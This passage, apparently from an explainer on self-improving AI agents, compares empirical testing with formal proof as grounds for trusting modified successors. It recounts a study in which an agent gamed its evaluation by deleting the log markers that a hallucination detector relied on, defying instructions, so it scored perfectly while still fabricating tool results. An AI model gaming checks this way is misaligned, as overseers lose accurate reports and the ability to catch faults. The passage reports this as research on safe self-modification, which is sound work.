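The best evidence that the meta agent itself had improved comes from testing it on an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. Zhang and colleagues kept each meta agent fixed for 50 rounds and measured how much it could improve a task agent. The original meta agent had a median gain of zero. Meta agents that had developed on paper review and robotics achieved a gain of 0.62, even when they started with the original task agent. They had acquired habits useful for many tasks, such as recording scores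 and writing notes for later generations. In one note, a meta agent wrote that the previous change had overcorrected, so that the agent now accepted 94 percent of the papers.

The advantage shrank in longer runs where the meta agent could keep changing. After 200 rounds, the transferred hyperagents scored 0.64 and those that started from scratch scored 0.61. The difference was not significant. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

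### What testing does to the question of trust

In the 2013 model, A1 needs the soundness schema to rely on A0's proofs. The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents don't need it, because an outer program runs the new agent and counts the tasks it solves. This test doesn't require establishing that the agent's reasoning is sound. It is repeated for every generation, which avoids the limit on trusted generations in the hierarchy T+3, T+2, T+1, T.

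This is possible because the outer program can run the successor before deciding whether to keep it, whereas A1 has to decide before A0 acts. Both teams ran new agents in isolated environments with time limits, where a bad version could do little harm. Such testing is much less useful when the successor's first real action might be irreversible, unless the test environment closely resembles the real one.

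A test also covers only the behaviour it samples. Two hundred tasks are enough to distinguish an agent that solves half of them from one that solves a fifth. But if an agent does something disastrous in one task out of a thousand, a 200-task test has about an 82 percent chance of missing it. A proof can cover every case in its formal description. The benchmarks here measured programming skill, not safety. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out something important, such as safety, self-improvement could amplify the resulting misalignment over successive generations.

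In Zhang and colleagues' own work, one agent gamed its test. The language model sometimes wrote out a made-up command and its result as plain text instead of running the command, and they set the system to reduce this behaviour. The agent's code put special markers in the log whenever it really used a tool. A detector looked for these markers in the model's own text, where they would show that the model was imitating a tool. This agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage, by removing the markers from the log despite instructions not to change them. The detector no longer worked, and the model still made up results. Another agent reached 1.67 without gaming the test.

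Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and found that such gaming was more frequent when the agents could see it. The Hyperagents team likewise withheld the final test tasks from the agents. This keeps agents from learning the answers but, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, does not stop them from gaming the scores that guide the search.

Requiring a proof might not have prevented this. If the goal is a high score from the detector, removing the markers is an improvement, and a Gödel machine with that goal might be able to prove that it is. Testing and proof both depend on people describing success correctly.

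With testing, people also have to trust the outer program, a fixed procedure that decides which of the agents' modified versions are kept. Like the divided rule, this arrangement gives self-modification a standard of its own, contrary to the naturalistic principle. Zhang and colleagues kept the procedure fixed in their main Hyperagents experiments partly for stability and safety, but they call making it editable a promising direction. An agent that could rewrite its own test would need a reason to accept the new test other than a high score on it.

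### Amin's reasonable reflection

In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026), Nada Amin, a computer scientist at Harvard, returns to the idea that each change should come with a proof. Amin starts from programming languages that let a program alter its own interpreter, the software that carries out its instructions. In a "reflective tower", that interpreter runs on another interpreter, which runs on another, and a program can change any of them. Such languages are hard to reason about. Mitchell Wand showed in 1998 that in one version, two pieces of code are safely interchangeable only if they are identical apart from the names of their variables.

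Amin's remedy is a gate between the levels. A person, a language model or a search program proposes a change with a proof, and the gate admits the change only if the proof is correct. The kernel of the proof assistant Lean, a small program, checks every step. As with Fallenstein and Soares's suggester, nobody has to trust the source of the proposal.

In Amin's main example, the proof must show that the new interpreter is a "conservative extension" of the old one, meaning that it can add new behaviour but must not change existing behaviour. Normally, a list to be evaluated starts with an operation, as in (+ 1 2), which gives 3. One change makes a number in that position mean multiplication, so that (2 3 4) gives 24. The gate accepts this change because (+ 1 2) still gives 3. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no proof can show that existing results stay the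 same. Each accepted change preserves existing behaviour, so the interpreter remains a conservative extension of the original after any number of changes.

In *lean-grey*, Amin's code for a tower with several levels, programs can modify part of the gate itself. Each gate follows a policy that sets what a proof must establish. The level above stores this policy, and a program can change it only through the gate one level further up. The Lean kernel is independent of the tower, and people have to trust it. Amin's separate program *lean-emerald*, a compact rebuild of the earlier *lean-sage*, includes a Lean proof that "pure" expressions, which do not modify anything, give the same result whatever gates are in place. This restores some of the ordinary reasoning about programs that Wand's result had ruled out.

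Amin does not discuss Löb's theorem. The example avoids the obstacle because the gate checks a particular proof, rather than relying on the fact that one exists, and because what the proof establishes does not depend on conclusions the new interpreter will reach later. In Fallenstein and Kumar's operating system, by contrast, a new version could replace the mechanism that approves updates, so the designers had to reason about proofs they had not seen.

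The conservative rule would be too strict for a self-improving AI. A better planner has to choose differently in some situations the old planner could already handle, and the gate would reject it for the same reason it rejects a change that doubles results. Amin allows other policies, such as requiring a proof that the new code meets a written specification. A gate with a safety specification would follow the rule Steinhardt proposed in 2013, and Fallenstein's reply would apply to it too. The Löbian obstacle returns if a new planner is safe only because it acts on Lean proofs that it will find for itself.

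Amin also mentions changes that add axioms to a formal theory, and lists the theory of repeated reflection among the open questions, citing Feferman's 1962 paper. A gate of this kind could let a system that starts with a weak theory T move to T+1, T+2 and beyond, with a Lean proof that each new theory is sound. The system could not reach Lean's own logic this way, because Lean would have to prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out if Lean's logic is consistent.
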